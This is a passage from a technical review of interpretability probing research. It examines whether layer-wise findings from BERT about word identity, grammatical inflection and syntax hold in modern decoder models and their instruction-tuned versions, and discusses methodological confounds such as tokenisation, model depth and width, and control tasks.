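| Coordinates per state | 768 | 4,096 |
| Pretraining text | 3.3 billion words | 15 trillion tokens |
| English words split into several tokens | 7% | 36% |
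| Post-training | none | several stages |

If a probe's score peaks at a different depth in Llama than in BERT, any of the differences in this table could be the reason. Some affect how the model processes language, but others affect only what the probe receives. Those can change how the probe's scores vary across layers even if both models process language in the same way.

### Context on one side

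A decoder's state at each word reflects only that word and the ones before it, so its state at the first word of the input contains no context. "Watch" is a noun in "Watch batteries are cheap" and a verb in "Watch the door", but a decoder computes the same state for it in both. A probe on that state cannot distinguish the two uses at any layer, so its accuracy levels off early. In BERT, accuracy can keep rising as each layer adds more information from the words that follow.

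*Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, a 2026 guide to comparing such states, therefore warns that a lower score in a decoder is evidence of weaker sensitivity to context only if the comparison controls for the word's position in the sentence. One solution is to test only words whose label can be determined from the preceding text. Another is to read the decoder's state at the end of the sentence, but that state also reflects all the other words and is used to predict the next token, so it isn't equivalent to BERT's state at the word.

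### Words in several pieces

A probe for word properties needs one vector per word, but tokenisers split many words into pieces. Li and Subramani found that GPT-2 splits 42% of the English words in their data, six times BERT's share. They use the last piece's state to represent each word. This makes sense for a decoder, because no earlier piece's state can reflect the whole word, but Li and Subramani note that it may not be the best choice for every model.

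If a tokeniser splits "jogged" into "jog" and "ged", the vector for "ged" at layer 0 suggests the past tense but doesn't identify the verb. Attention has to bring in information from "jog" first, so the curve for word identity starts low and climbs over the first few layers. If the tokeniser keeps "jogged" whole, the curve starts high.

Li and Subramani's Russian results fit this explanation. At layer 0, a linear probe recovers a word's dictionary form with 90% accuracy in a small model with a tokeniser made for Russian, but with 32% accuracy in Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose tokeniser serves many languages. A quarter of the way up the network, the accuracies are 85% and 90% respectively. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the tokeniser is only the most likely cause. Leaving out split words would avoid the problem, but most of the remaining words would be common ones, which are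 easier for probes.

Probing results also depend on the text around the word. Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026), in *Where meaning lives*, probed five encoders and five recent decoders for 58 properties of words, such as frequency and emotional tone. They presented each word alone, in the question "What is the meaning of the word …?", and in 50 ordinary sentences, averaging its states across them. When words were presented alone, probing performance peaked more sharply and in later layers. With context, it was flatter, staying at 80–90% of its maximum through much of the network. Changing how words were presented affected the results about as much as changing the model, so if two studies presented words differently, a difference between their results may have nothing to do with the models.

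### Twelve layers against thirty-two

BERT-base has 12 layers and Llama 3.1 8B has 32, so layer 8 is at a relative depth of 0.67 in BERT-base but 0.25 in Llama, where a relative depth of 0.67 would be about layer 21. If a property peaks at layer 8 in both models, it peaks at the same layer number but much earlier in Llama relative to the model's total depth.

Whether to compare layers by absolute or relative depth depends on how models use extra layers. Absolute depth is better if a computation takes a fixed number of steps, and relative depth is better if a deeper model spreads the same work over more layers. Tenney, Das and Pavlick's results for BERT-base and BERT-large favour relative depth, but those two models were trained with the same recipe. Relative depth is also less precise for BERT-base, where one layer is 8% of the model, than for Llama, where it is 3%, so small differences between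 their peaks mean little.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compares models at a fixed two thirds of their depth. This avoids picking the best layer for each model, but it assumes that this depth is comparable across models. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, give a reason to doubt that. They measured where the main directions along which a model's states vary turn most sharply from layer to layer. This turn came, on average, at a relative depth of 0.56 in encoders trained to produce a single vector per text, 0.89 in decoders trained for the same task, and 0.78 in six base decoders. A depth of two thirds is therefore after the average turn in the first group and before it in the other two. The groups also differ in size and data, so the comparison doesn't show what causes the gap.

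### Wider states and the number of labels

A linear probe has one weight per coordinate for each class, so a wider state gives it more weights. Li and Subramani's English data have 8 grammatical forms and 7,848 dictionary words:

| Classes | 768 coordinates | 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 8 grammatical forms | 6,144 weights | 32,768 weights |
| 7,848 dictionary words | 6,027,264 weights | 32,145,408 weights |

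The data contain 54,816 words, so the largest of these probes has almost 600 weights per labelled word. The width of the states also affects how much a probe can memorise. If no example's state is a weighted sum of the others, a weighted sum of $d$ coordinates can fit any two-way labelling of up to $d$ examples, which means 768 arbitrary labels for BERT-base and 4,096 for Llama. Accuracy on a control task can therefore rise, and selectivity fall, just because the states are wider. Durrani and colleagues saw selectivity rise in BERT when they gave the probe fewer coordinates. Researchers can reduce both models' states to the same number of coordinates, but this may discard more information from the wider model.

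The number of labels can favour the larger model instead. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. Their error measure is the share of true–false pairs that the probe ranks the wrong way round, so guessing gives 0.5. For a probe that reads all layers of a Qwen2.5 model, the error with $D$ labels and $N$ billion parameters is roughly

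$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \big(0.5 - E(N)\big)\,\frac{3400}{3400 + D\sqrt{N}}, \qquad E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

Here $E(N)$ is the error that remains with unlimited labels. With 1,000 labels, the formula gives errors of 0.44 for the 0.5B model and 0.18 for the 72B model, a gap of 0.26. With unlimited labels, the errors are 0.17 and 0.06, and the gap is 0.12. More than half of the gap at 1,000 labels comes from the small model's probe needing more examples. The formula is typically off by about 0.03, and its constants may not apply to grammar, but a single score from a small training set reflects both how much a probe can recover and how quickly it learns.

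### A few very large coordinates

Some models have a few coordinates that are far larger than the rest. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 1.5B they reach about 8,000, while the largest values in Llama 3 8B are 30 to 40, according to Li and Subramani. This can distort a probe's results, because training usually penalises the squares of the probe's weights to discourage memorisation. Suppose one coordinate varies by about 1,000 between words and another by about 1. To affect the probe's sum equally, they need weights of 0.001 and 1, whose squares are 0.000001 and 1. The penalty therefore falls almost entirely on the second coordinate, even if that is the informative one. The probe's score may then dip in the layers with large coordinates although the information is still there.

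The usual remedy is to standardise each coordinate at each layer:

$$z_j = \frac{h_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the coordinate's mean and standard deviation over the training examples. Every coordinate then varies by a similar amount.

The size of a model's states also matters when a researcher applies a base model's probe to the post-trained version. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the states of Gemma 2 2B are larger in its chat version than in its base version. Suppose a probe has an offset of −3 and the weighted coordinates of some word add up to 2. The total is −1, so the probe classifies the word as a noun. If post-training doubles the state, the total becomes 4 − 3 = 1 and the probe classifies the word as a verb, although the state still points in the same direction.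 Laubrock standardises each version of a model with its own statistics, so the test concerns only the direction, but it then can't detect a real shift in the average state.

### Plain text or a chat template

An assistant receives a conversation in a fixed format called a chat template. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the template assigns each message a role, such as system or user, and converts the messages into tokens with special markers around them. Post-training uses this format throughout, whereas BERT and base models normally receive plain text. If a study gives plain text to the base model and templated text to the assistant, any difference in their probing results could come from the changed weights or the changed input.

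*As a Language Model* (2026) separates the effects of instruction tuning and the chat template by comparing base and instruction-tuned models with the template on and off. Laubrock compares each assistant with its base model on the same plain prompt, and marks comparisons across formats as confounded. The plain prompt isolates the effect of the weights, but few people use an assistant without its template. In a decoder, only the part of the template before the user's text can change the hidden states of that text, because tokens can't affect earlier positions.

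A comparison therefore has to account for which position the probe reads. Jawahar and colleagues probed BERT's activations at the marker that starts the input. In a decoder, the activations at that position would contain nothing about the sentence. Studies of decoders usually probe the last token or an average over many tokens, and this choice can change the results. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used probes to predict the preferences of Gemma 3 27B. Probes at three positions on the boundary between the user's turn and the assistant's performed almost equally well, while probes on the average over the content tokens did visibly worse.

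In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), a direction fitted at the last token did worse when the researchers applied it to every token and kept the highest score. A probe trained on the other tokens might still find the information along a different direction. With a chat template, the last token belongs to the template rather than the text, and Minder and colleagues found that some features specific to the chat model involve template tokens. A change at that position may not exist at the words themselves, so Laubrock reads both positions.

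### Model sets that separate the causes

Comparing models that differ in only one or two respects avoids many of these problems. For encoders and decoders, the best set is Ettin, which Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) describe in *Seq vs Seq*. It pairs an encoder with a decoder at six sizes, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in a pair have the same number of layers and the same width, and they train on the same text, up to 2 trillion tokens. They differ in both attention direction and training task, so a difference in their layer profiles could come from either. The encoder predicts only the tokens hidden from it, 30% of the text for most of training, while the decoder predicts every token. The two largest sizes both have 28 layers but are 1,024 and 1,792 coordinates wide, so they offer a rare chance to vary width without depth.

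In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) trained 1,154 small models, each with at most 125 million parameters, on 350 languages, using GPT-2's design and one language per model. They matched the amount of text by content. Khmer needs 3.91 times as many bytes as English to express the same thing, so a Khmer dataset with that many more bytes counts as the same size. This isolates the effect of language much better than comparing the seven BERT models of Kunz and Kuhlmann, which also differed in other ways. But each Goldfish model has its own tokeniser, so the tokeniser still varies with the language, as do the quality and topics of the available text. The 100MB and 1GB versions for a language share a design, which makes them useful for studying the effect of the amount of training text.

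Comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, holds the architecture constant while the amount of training varies. *Pythia* (2023) provides checkpoints for decoders of several sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. Training took 143,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and additional ones near the start, according to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024). Weight adjustments shrink over most of training, so a halfway checkpoint isn't equivalent to a model that finished training on half the data. Comparing models of different sizes holds the data constant but changes depth and width together. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* leaves out the 2.8B Pythia model because its checkpoints may not match the recorded data order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*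 (2025) runs every Pythia model at higher numerical precision because of a known problem with the precision used in training.

OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, has checkpoints from pretraining, midtraining and post-training, but they don't come from one continuous training run. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) notes that the 7B and 13B base models are merged from several midtraining runs, so part of the change just before post-training comes from the merging.

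OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 also have checkpoints after each stage of post-training. All versions of a model have the same depth, width and tokeniser, so most of the problems above disappear and a probe trained on the base model can run unchanged on the later versions. However, each stage still changes the data and the training method together. Its effect may also depend on the earlier stages, so a comparison before and after DPO measures what DPO does to a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning.

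The order of the stages isn't always obvious either. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning of Olmo 3's Instruct model starts from a fine-tuned version of the reasoning model, Think. Comparing the base model with the first Instruct checkpoint therefore covers two rounds of fine-tuning. The RL-Zero models skip fine-tuning and DPO, so comparing them with the base model isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Even the base model's training included some assistant-style data, since *Olmo 3* reports that the developers deliberately added instructions and reasoning traces in midtraining. A comparison that starts from the base model may underestimate the effect of such data, and a checkpoint from before midtraining would be a better starting point. Some models, such as Qwen3 32B, have no released base version, so the comparison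 is impossible.

None of these sets of models covers every difference between BERT and a current assistant. Ettin includes encoders but stops at 1 billion parameters, and the models with checkpoints for each post-training stage are all decoders. Researchers therefore have to measure the effect of each change separately, and adding those effects together assumes that they don't depend on one another. But post-training might alter the states of an 8-billion-parameter decoder quite differently from those of a model the size of BERT.

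## Are a word's identity and grammatical form still found in the same layers?

Grammatical form is mostly still found in the same layers, but word identity only partly is. Li and Subramani ran the most direct test so far, using the same probes on BERT, GPT-2 and newer decoders. The final version of their paper, presented at ACL in July 2026, covers 25 models and six languages. In both older and newer models, a probe can identify a word's grammatical form at almost any layer. Probes for word identity become less accurate towards the top layers in both groups. Their accuracy falls steadily in BERT and GPT-2, but in several newer decoders it stays high until the last quarter of the network.

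### Two labels for every word

Each word is labeled with its lexeme, which is its dictionary identity, and its inflection, which is its grammatical form. For example, "walked" has the lexeme *walk* and the inflection "past tense". The words are nouns, verbs and adjectives from Universal Dependencies, a collection of grammatically annotated sentences in many languages. The eight English inflections are unevenly distributed, with singular nouns making up 36% of the words and comparatives and superlatives together just 1.2%. The probes are trained on 70% of the words and tested on another 20%.

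Li and Subramani trained two probes at every layer, using the state of the word's last piece. The first is ridge regression, a linear probe. Put the training states in the rows of a matrix $H$, and let $Y$ have a row for each word, with a 1 in the column of the correct label and 0 elsewhere. The weights are

$$W = \arg\min_W \; \lVert HW - Y \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2 = (H^\top H + \lambda I)^{-1} H^\top Y$$

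where $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. For a new state $h$, the probe picks the label with the highest value in $h^\top W$. The second probe is a small neural network, which picks the highest value in

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Both probes also train on random control labels in the style of Hewitt and Liang.

Nineteen of the 25 models have English results for both properties. Each of the other five languages has results from six models: four versions of Qwen2.5, Google's multilingual mT5, and the Goldfish model for that language. Several of the 25 models are versions of one another, so they provide far fewer than 25 independent tests.

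### Grammatical form is readable almost everywhere

From a quarter of the way up the network onward, the neural-network probe gets between 91% and 99% of English inflections right in every model, except at the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, where it gets 84%. Always answering "singular noun" would score 36%.

These scores are limited evidence of how the models use context, because in all but two of them the probe already scores 90% or more at layer 0, before the model has processed any context. An English word usually shows its own inflection, and according to the first version of the paper, ambiguous forms, such as "walk" as an infinitive or a present tense, were not examined separately. The averages also hide weaker results on rare forms. Over all layers of BERT-base, the linear probe identifies only 76% of superlatives, but this hardly affects the total because only one word in two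 hundred is a superlative.

Selectivity is better evidence. At layer 0 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probe scores 92% on the real labels and 87% on random ones, a selectivity of only 5 points, so nearly all of its success there could come from memorising words. A quarter of the way up, it scores 97% on the real labels but only 52% on the random ones, a selectivity of 45 points. Memorisation can no longer explain the real score, so the probe must be using something that different past-tense verbs have in common. Halfway up the network, selectivity for inflection is between 37 and 65 points in all 19 models, old and new. This is the study's strongest evidence that a BERT-era finding holds for newer models.

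The linear probe stays above 90% from a quarter of the way up the model in every language except Turkish. In Turkish, it peaks at 92% in Qwen2.5 7B and falls to 84% at the top, and it never exceeds 87% in Qwen2.5 1.5B. These lower scores seem to be due more to Qwen2.5 and its tokeniser than to the language, because the Goldfish model trained only on Turkish stays between 90% and 93% on the same sample. Turkish words can carry many suffixes, and the Turkish sample is the smallest, with 20,881 words, but Goldfish was tested under both conditions too.

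### Word identity fades, but not in the same way

These are the neural-network probe's scores for English lexemes, in per cent, by relative depth:

| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 90.6 | 88.8 | 80.8 | 71.9 | 62.9 |
| DeBERTa v3 large | 92.0 | 88.5 | 78.1 | 57.4 | 31.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 90.6 | 88.4 | 84.4 | 73.4 | 57.1 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 97.6 | 89.1 | 82.3 | 68.3 | 65.5 |
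| Gemma 2 2B | 93.9 | 86.8 | 73.2 | 81.2 | 50.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 82.5 | 87.7 | 83.3 | 84.5 | 62.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.3 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 84.0 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 81.8 | 50.6 |

Li and Subramani describe a consistent pattern in which lexical identity is prominent early and weakens with depth. Accuracy does end lower than it starts in every model, but the decline is not always steady. The first four models lose accuracy at every step, while three of the last four are at 82% or more three quarters of the way through the layers and then drop. Gemma 2 falls, partly recovers and falls again.

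The first version of the paper fits a straight line to the linear probe's accuracy across the layers and reports the slope and the fit ($R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect line). The line falls 37 points over the network for BERT-base, with an $R^2$ of 0.99, and 62 points for DeBERTa v3, a later encoder from Microsoft, with the same fit. GPT-2 loses 26 to 30 points, also close to a straight line. For Llama 3.1 8B, the line falls only 11 points and the $R^2$ is 0.19, so a steady decline describes it poorly. The fit is also loose for Gemma 2 2B (0.41) and OLMo 2 7B (0.57). Encoders lose the most, but attention in both directions can't explain the steadiness of the decline, because GPT-2 and Pythia are decoders and decline just as steadily.

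Later work on newer models supports the less tidy picture. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to identify the input token from its state in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. The probe maps the state to a vector and compares it with every entry in the model's table of token vectors. Accuracy starts high, falls to its lowest point around the middle layers, partly recovers, and drops again near the end. The dip also appears in a variant of Gemma 3 adapted to read in both directions. Subramani is an author of both papers, and a token is not the same as a lexeme, but the models and text are different, and the accuracy pattern resembles Gemma 2's.

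Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether a text's wording still affects its representation in layers where the tokens are hard to decode. At each layer, they compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that shares most of its words but means something else. They checked whether the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. This test failed most often in the middle layers, where token identity was also least decodable. A low score on an identity probe therefore doesn't show that a layer represents meaning instead of wording.

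### A control task that is nearly the real task

Selectivity for lexemes is low. Halfway up the network, it is 0 to 15 points in English, compared with 37 to 65 for inflection. The first version concluded from such figures that models "primarily memorize lexical relationships, but learn generalizable patterns for inflection". The memorising would be more accurately attributed to the probe than to the models, and even then the comparison between lexemes and inflection is unfair.

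The control task for lexemes gives each word form a random lexeme label. From the probe's point of view this is almost the same job as the real one, because the link between the state for "table" and label number 4,217 is arbitrary either way. The real task is easier only where several forms share a lexeme, since learning "walk" and "walks" can then help with "walked". In a language with one form per lexeme, the two tasks would be equally hard and selectivity would be zero whatever the model represents. The results across languages follow this closely. The last column gives the linear probe's selectivity in points, halfway up Qwen2.5 7B:

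| Language | Lexemes | Word forms | Forms per lexeme | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 11,184 | 11,237 | 1.00 | −0.1 |
| German | 24,140 | 31,890 | 1.32 | 10.4 |
| English | 7,848 | 11,720 | 1.49 | 12.1 |
| French | 13,804 | 24,485 | 1.77 | 14.5 |
| Russian | 20,943 | 59,830 | 2.86 | 21.8 |
| Turkish | 3,776 | 11,680 | 3.09 | 0.3 |

Five of the six languages fit the pattern exactly. Turkish does not, perhaps because each of its forms appears fewer than two times on average, which gives the probe few examples to generalise from. Turkish selectivity is 12.8 points with the neural-network probe.

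The number of labels also affects control accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four words have the states (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). If every word has its own label, a linear probe can use each word's state as the weights for its label, and the right label always gets the highest sum. If the first and third words instead share tag A and the other two share tag B, both pairs have the same midpoint, (0, 0), so no weighted sum can separate A from B. The lexeme control is like the first case because it has thousands of labels with one or two word forms each. The inflection control is like the second because it spreads eight random tags over thousands of forms. Control accuracy will therefore tend to be high for lexemes and low for inflections in any model with distinct word vectors.

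Low selectivity doesn't show that lexemes are missing from the states, but it limits what we can conclude from the falling curve, because the curve mostly tracks how easily a probe can recognise a particular word form. Whether the model represents *walk* as something that "walk", "walks" and "walked" share is a separate question. Training a probe on some forms of each lexeme and testing it on the others would measure this directly.

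### Does word identity become non-linear?

The first version also claimed that lexical information becomes increasingly non-linear in deeper layers, because the neural network probe did better than the linear probe on lexemes while the two tied on inflection. If that were right, a drop in the linear probe's accuracy on lexemes would mostly reflect a change in how word identity is encoded rather than a loss of it.

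The claim depended heavily on the model. For nouns, averaged over all layers, the neural network beats the linear probe by 14 points in BERT-base (78% against 64%) but by only 2 in Llama 3.1 8B, and it does 8 points worse in Pythia 6.9B. In the final version, Li and Subramani concluded that the neural network, the more flexible probe, mostly memorises. The selectivity figures support this. Halfway through OLMo 2 7B's layers, lexeme selectivity is 15 points for the linear probe and 12 for the neural network. In Qwen2.5 7B, the corresponding figures are 12 and 7.

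At the top of the network, the flexible probe can do much worse than the linear probe. In the last layer of Qwen2.5 7B, it scores 25 to 34 points lower in all five languages other than English. The linear probe's scores show that the information is there, and a wide enough neural network can imitate any linear probe, so the shortfall must come from the flexible probe's size or training. This probably affects the English table above too, since those scores come from the same kind of probe. The drop in the table's last column is likely overstated but real, since the linear probe on Qwen2.5 7B also declines in the other languages, from 94–98% a quarter of the way up the network to 65–78% at the top.

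### Base models and their assistants

Six of the models come in a base and an instruction-tuned version. These are the results for two of the pairs in English, again for the neural-network probe and in per cent:

| Model | Property | Version | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Inflection | base | 94.0 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.5 | 94.6 |
| | | instruct | 91.9 | 97.3 | 96.5 | 97.3 | 96.0 |
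| | Lexeme | base | 93.9 | 86.8 | 73.2 | 81.2 | 50.6 |
| | | instruct | 89.0 | 87.4 | 73.1 | 83.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Inflection | base | 92.0 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 95.8 |
| | | instruct | 92.0 | 97.2 | 97.7 | 97.7 | 96.4 |
| | Lexeme | base | 86.3 | 80.8 | 85.7 | 84.0 | 56.8 |
| | | instruct | 86.3 | 82.1 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 60.5 |

The assistants have nearly the same layer profiles as their base models, including Gemma's dip in the middle. The remaining differences are hard to interpret because training the probe adds noise. At layer 0, where the probe reads only the looked-up vectors, Qwen2.5 1.5B and its assistant differ by 6 points on English lexemes but by at most 0.3 points in the other five languages. Post-training has evidently changed the vectors very little, so most of the 6 points is probably chance.

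In all six pairs, the assistant's last layer scores higher on English lexemes than the base model's, by 0.2 to 8 points. This might mean that post-training leaves slightly more information about the current word in the final state. But in the other languages, the assistant scores higher in four of the ten linear-probe comparisons from the two Qwen2.5 pairs and lower in six, so the effect is not established even for these models.

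Results vary more for rare forms such as comparatives, of which the test set has only 76. With instruction tuning, the linear probe's average accuracy on comparatives falls from 80% to 65% in Qwen2.5 1.5B but rises from 80% to 86% in Gemma 2 2B. Rizwan and colleagues found a similar division by depth in newer models. On their paraphrase test, base and instruction-tuned versions score similarly up to about the middle of the network, and the instruction-tuned versions improve faster in the layers above it.

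Li and Subramani trained a new probe on each version. Their results therefore suggest that the information is still found in the same layers, but they don't show whether it still lies along the same direction.

### What happens during pretraining

Li and Subramani ran the same probes on training checkpoints from OLMo 2 7B (steps 5,000 to 734,000 of 928,000) and Pythia 6.9B (steps 1 to 111,000 of 143,000). Accuracy on inflection is high and flat across all checkpoints and layers. Accuracy on lexemes peaks early in training and then slowly declines, especially in deeper layers. The final abstract describes inflectional structure as stabilising early while the representation of word identity keeps evolving.

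High probe accuracy for inflection at every Pythia checkpoint can't show when the model learned inflection. After one training step, Pythia is practically a random network and can't have learned English grammar. A probe that does well there must be memorising which words take which labels, as it apparently does at layer 0 of the finished models. To find out when the model learned inflection, one would need to see when selectivity rises.

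The lexeme result is easier to believe, since memorisation can't explain a fall in accuracy. A random network scrambles its input but keeps words easy to tell apart. As training continues, the deeper layers come to hold other information. Jawahar and colleagues saw the same pattern for sentence length in BERT's top layers.

### How early layers assemble a word

When the tokeniser splits a word, the model has to build up the word's identity over the early layers before that identity starts to fade, so "prominent early" is not quite right for these words. The Russian results for Qwen2.5 1.5B already showed this rise. In Qwen2.5 7B, the linear probe's accuracy on lexemes also rises over the first quarter of the network, from 54% to 94% in French and from 48% to 94% in German.

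Researchers call the building step detokenisation. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) describes an early sign of it, in neurons that responded to "Libertarian" even though the tokeniser had split the word into "Libert" and "arian". Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, used interventions to work out the steps. They took 8,933 English words that the tokeniser of Llama 2 7B keeps whole, and gave the model each word once whole and once split in two. They counted a split as successful if the state of the second piece, near the top of the network, pointed in almost the same direction as the state of the whole word. For example, "Po" + "or" succeeds, with a cosine similarity of 0.91 (1 means the same direction), while "Err" + "or" fails, at 0.48.

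The splits "err" + "or" and "po" + "or" end in the same piece, so any difference between them must come from the first piece through attention. Busigin and Pinter ran "err" + "or", replaced the output of one attention step at "or" with the output from the "po" + "or" run, and let the model continue. In the second layer, this single replacement closed 53% of the gap between the failed run and a successful "poor". They then used pairs with the same first piece, such as "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od". For these pairs, replacing the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while replacing the output of the feed-forward step in the same layer closed 53%. So attention brings in a signal about the first piece, and the feed-forward step combines it with the second.

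Both steps appeared in all twelve decoders Busigin and Pinter tested, from eight families, but at different depths. Most current models use rotary position embeddings, which let attention use the distance between two tokens directly, and need one to five layers. GPT-2-style models, which add a learned vector for each position in the text, need five to ten. Busigin and Pinter suggest that these models must first compute from two absolute positions that the pieces are adjacent, though they haven't tested this. This means a probe can find word-level information later in a GPT-2-style model for a reason unrelated to grammar or meaning.

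The main limitation is that the experiment used only words that have a whole-word token to serve as the reference, which excludes the rare words and names that tokenisers split in practice. Evidence from a harsher kind of splitting suggests that the process is robust. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) reports experiments in which models received text one character at a time. Comparing the hidden states with the models' tables of token vectors recovered between 51% and 97% of the original tokens, depending on the model and the dataset.

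### Harder to read, or gone?

A falling curve could mean that the upper layers have discarded the word's identity. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026) argue something close to this in *TIDE*. A standard model looks up each token only once, at the input. In a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, they swapped similar tokens, such as "their" and "there" or "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen", in otherwise identical sentences. The hidden states for the two versions stayed very close together until the last few layers. They write that later layers cannot recover such a distinction once the middle layers erase it.

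For decoders, a mathematical result rules out the literal version of this claim. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different texts almost never lead to the same final state. Write $r(s; \theta)$ for the state at the last token of text $s$ in a model with weights $\theta$. Then, with probability 1 over the random starting weights,

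$$s \neq s' \;\Rightarrow\; r(s; \theta) \neq r(s'; \theta)$$

The argument starts from the fact that the state is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the weights. So for any two texts, the difference between their states is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with measure zero. It isn't zero for all weights, because one can construct weights that give the two texts different states. Random initialisation followed by gradient descent has probability 0 of landing in the measure-zero set. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two texts had the same state.

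They then recovered texts exactly from the states at a single layer. Their algorithm tries tokens in the first position until the model produces the observed first state, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that the conditions of the proof hold for GPT-2 and says that the difficult part is recovering the text efficiently. An algorithm that can run the whole model on every candidate is much more powerful than a weighted sum.

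In a decoder, then, falling lexeme accuracy means that the word is harder for a small probe to read. The proof doesn't cover encoders such as BERT. Jaiswal and colleagues still have a point that a distinction can survive in the numbers but be of little use to later layers, because the feed-forward step can enlarge a tiny difference between two states only by a limited factor.

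## Do syntax and meaning still appear in the order reported for BERT?

The order reported for BERT holds only loosely in newer decoders. Tenney and colleagues reported that parts of speech come first in BERT, then phrases and dependencies, then semantic roles and coreference. In newer decoders, syntax trees are still easiest to decode around the middle of the network, and sentence meaning still becomes decodable later than the pattern of parts of speech. The finer order of tasks remains unconfirmed, and there is very little evidence that later layers build meaning from the syntax in earlier ones. The clearest change is that some information about word meaning peaks in the top layers of encoders, but almost none peaks there in decoders.

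### The eight-task result

Li and Subramani came closest to repeating the original study on modern models. The October 2025 version of their paper, *Echoes of BERT*, covered 25 models and eight linguistic tasks and concluded that the order persists. The final version covers the same 25 models but only word identity and inflection, and it no longer draws that conclusion.

The eight-task result was the most direct evidence that the order carries over, but the final paper dropped the claim. Authors narrow papers for many reasons, so the omission doesn't refute the result, but the result is best treated as preliminary. A full repeat would also have to address Niu and colleagues' finding that a task can get a later average position just because its gains are more spread out.

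The two remaining properties can't show whether syntax precedes meaning. A version of the paper without the eight tasks still presents its results as support for a hierarchical view of transformers, but the curve for inflection is nearly flat, so inflection can't be placed before or after another property. A probe can also predict both properties largely from the word itself. To test the order, researchers need one property that depends on how the words of a sentence combine and another that depends on what the sentence means.

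### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"The order still holds" can mean at least three things. It can mean that syntax is easiest to decode in the middle layers, which one curve of probing accuracy by layer can show. It can mean that several properties peak in a fixed order, which requires comparing their curves. Or it can mean that the layers form stages, with later layers using syntax from earlier layers to compute meaning. Probing curves can't establish this third claim because it is causal.

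Suppose, hypothetically, that probes for syntax and meaning both peak at layer 16 of a 32-layer model. The middle layers are then best for syntax, but syntax doesn't come before meaning. If meaning peaks at layer 20 instead, syntax does come first, but the model may still not work in stages, because layer 20 could derive meaning from the words without using the syntax trees at layer 16.

### Syntax trees are still easiest to read near the middle

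Graichen and colleagues found 56 probing studies that report where syntactic information is strongest, most often in the middle layers. They add that these studies usually describe syntax as encoded more strongly in those layers, not exclusively there, and that studies draw the line between "middle" and "upper" differently. Since most of the literature is about BERT and its relatives, the tally provides little evidence about newer decoders.

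Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained Hewitt and Manning's structural probe on every layer of eight models, including two from the Qwen2.5 family. These are the layers where the probe recovered the most correct links:

| Model | Type | Layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | encoder | 12 | 7 | 0.58 |
| BERT-large | encoder | 24 | 15 | 0.63 |
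| RoBERTa-base | encoder | 12 | 4 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 24 | 5 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 small | decoder | 12 | 7 | 0.58 |
| GPT-2 medium | decoder | 24 | 11 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | decoder | 24 | 13 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | decoder | 28 | 19 | 0.68 |

The BERT results match Hewitt and Manning's, and the peaks in the two Qwen models are at about the same relative depth. On this evidence, the peak for syntax trees has not moved earlier in newer decoders. It does come much earlier in RoBERTa, an encoder with nearly the same design as BERT but a different training recipe. In this small sample, the training recipe made more difference than the direction of attention or the age of the model. The main weakness is that both Qwen models are small and come from one family, so the results may not extend to a model with 70 billion parameters.

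### What the tree score leaves out

A structural probe's overall score hides large differences in performance between kinds of sentences. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) used the structural probe and a variant, the Polar Probe, which also predicts the direction and type of each syntactic link. They trained both probes on layer 16 of BERT-large and of two decoders from 2023, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and tested them on ordinary text and on 80,000 generated sentences that varied one feature at a time.

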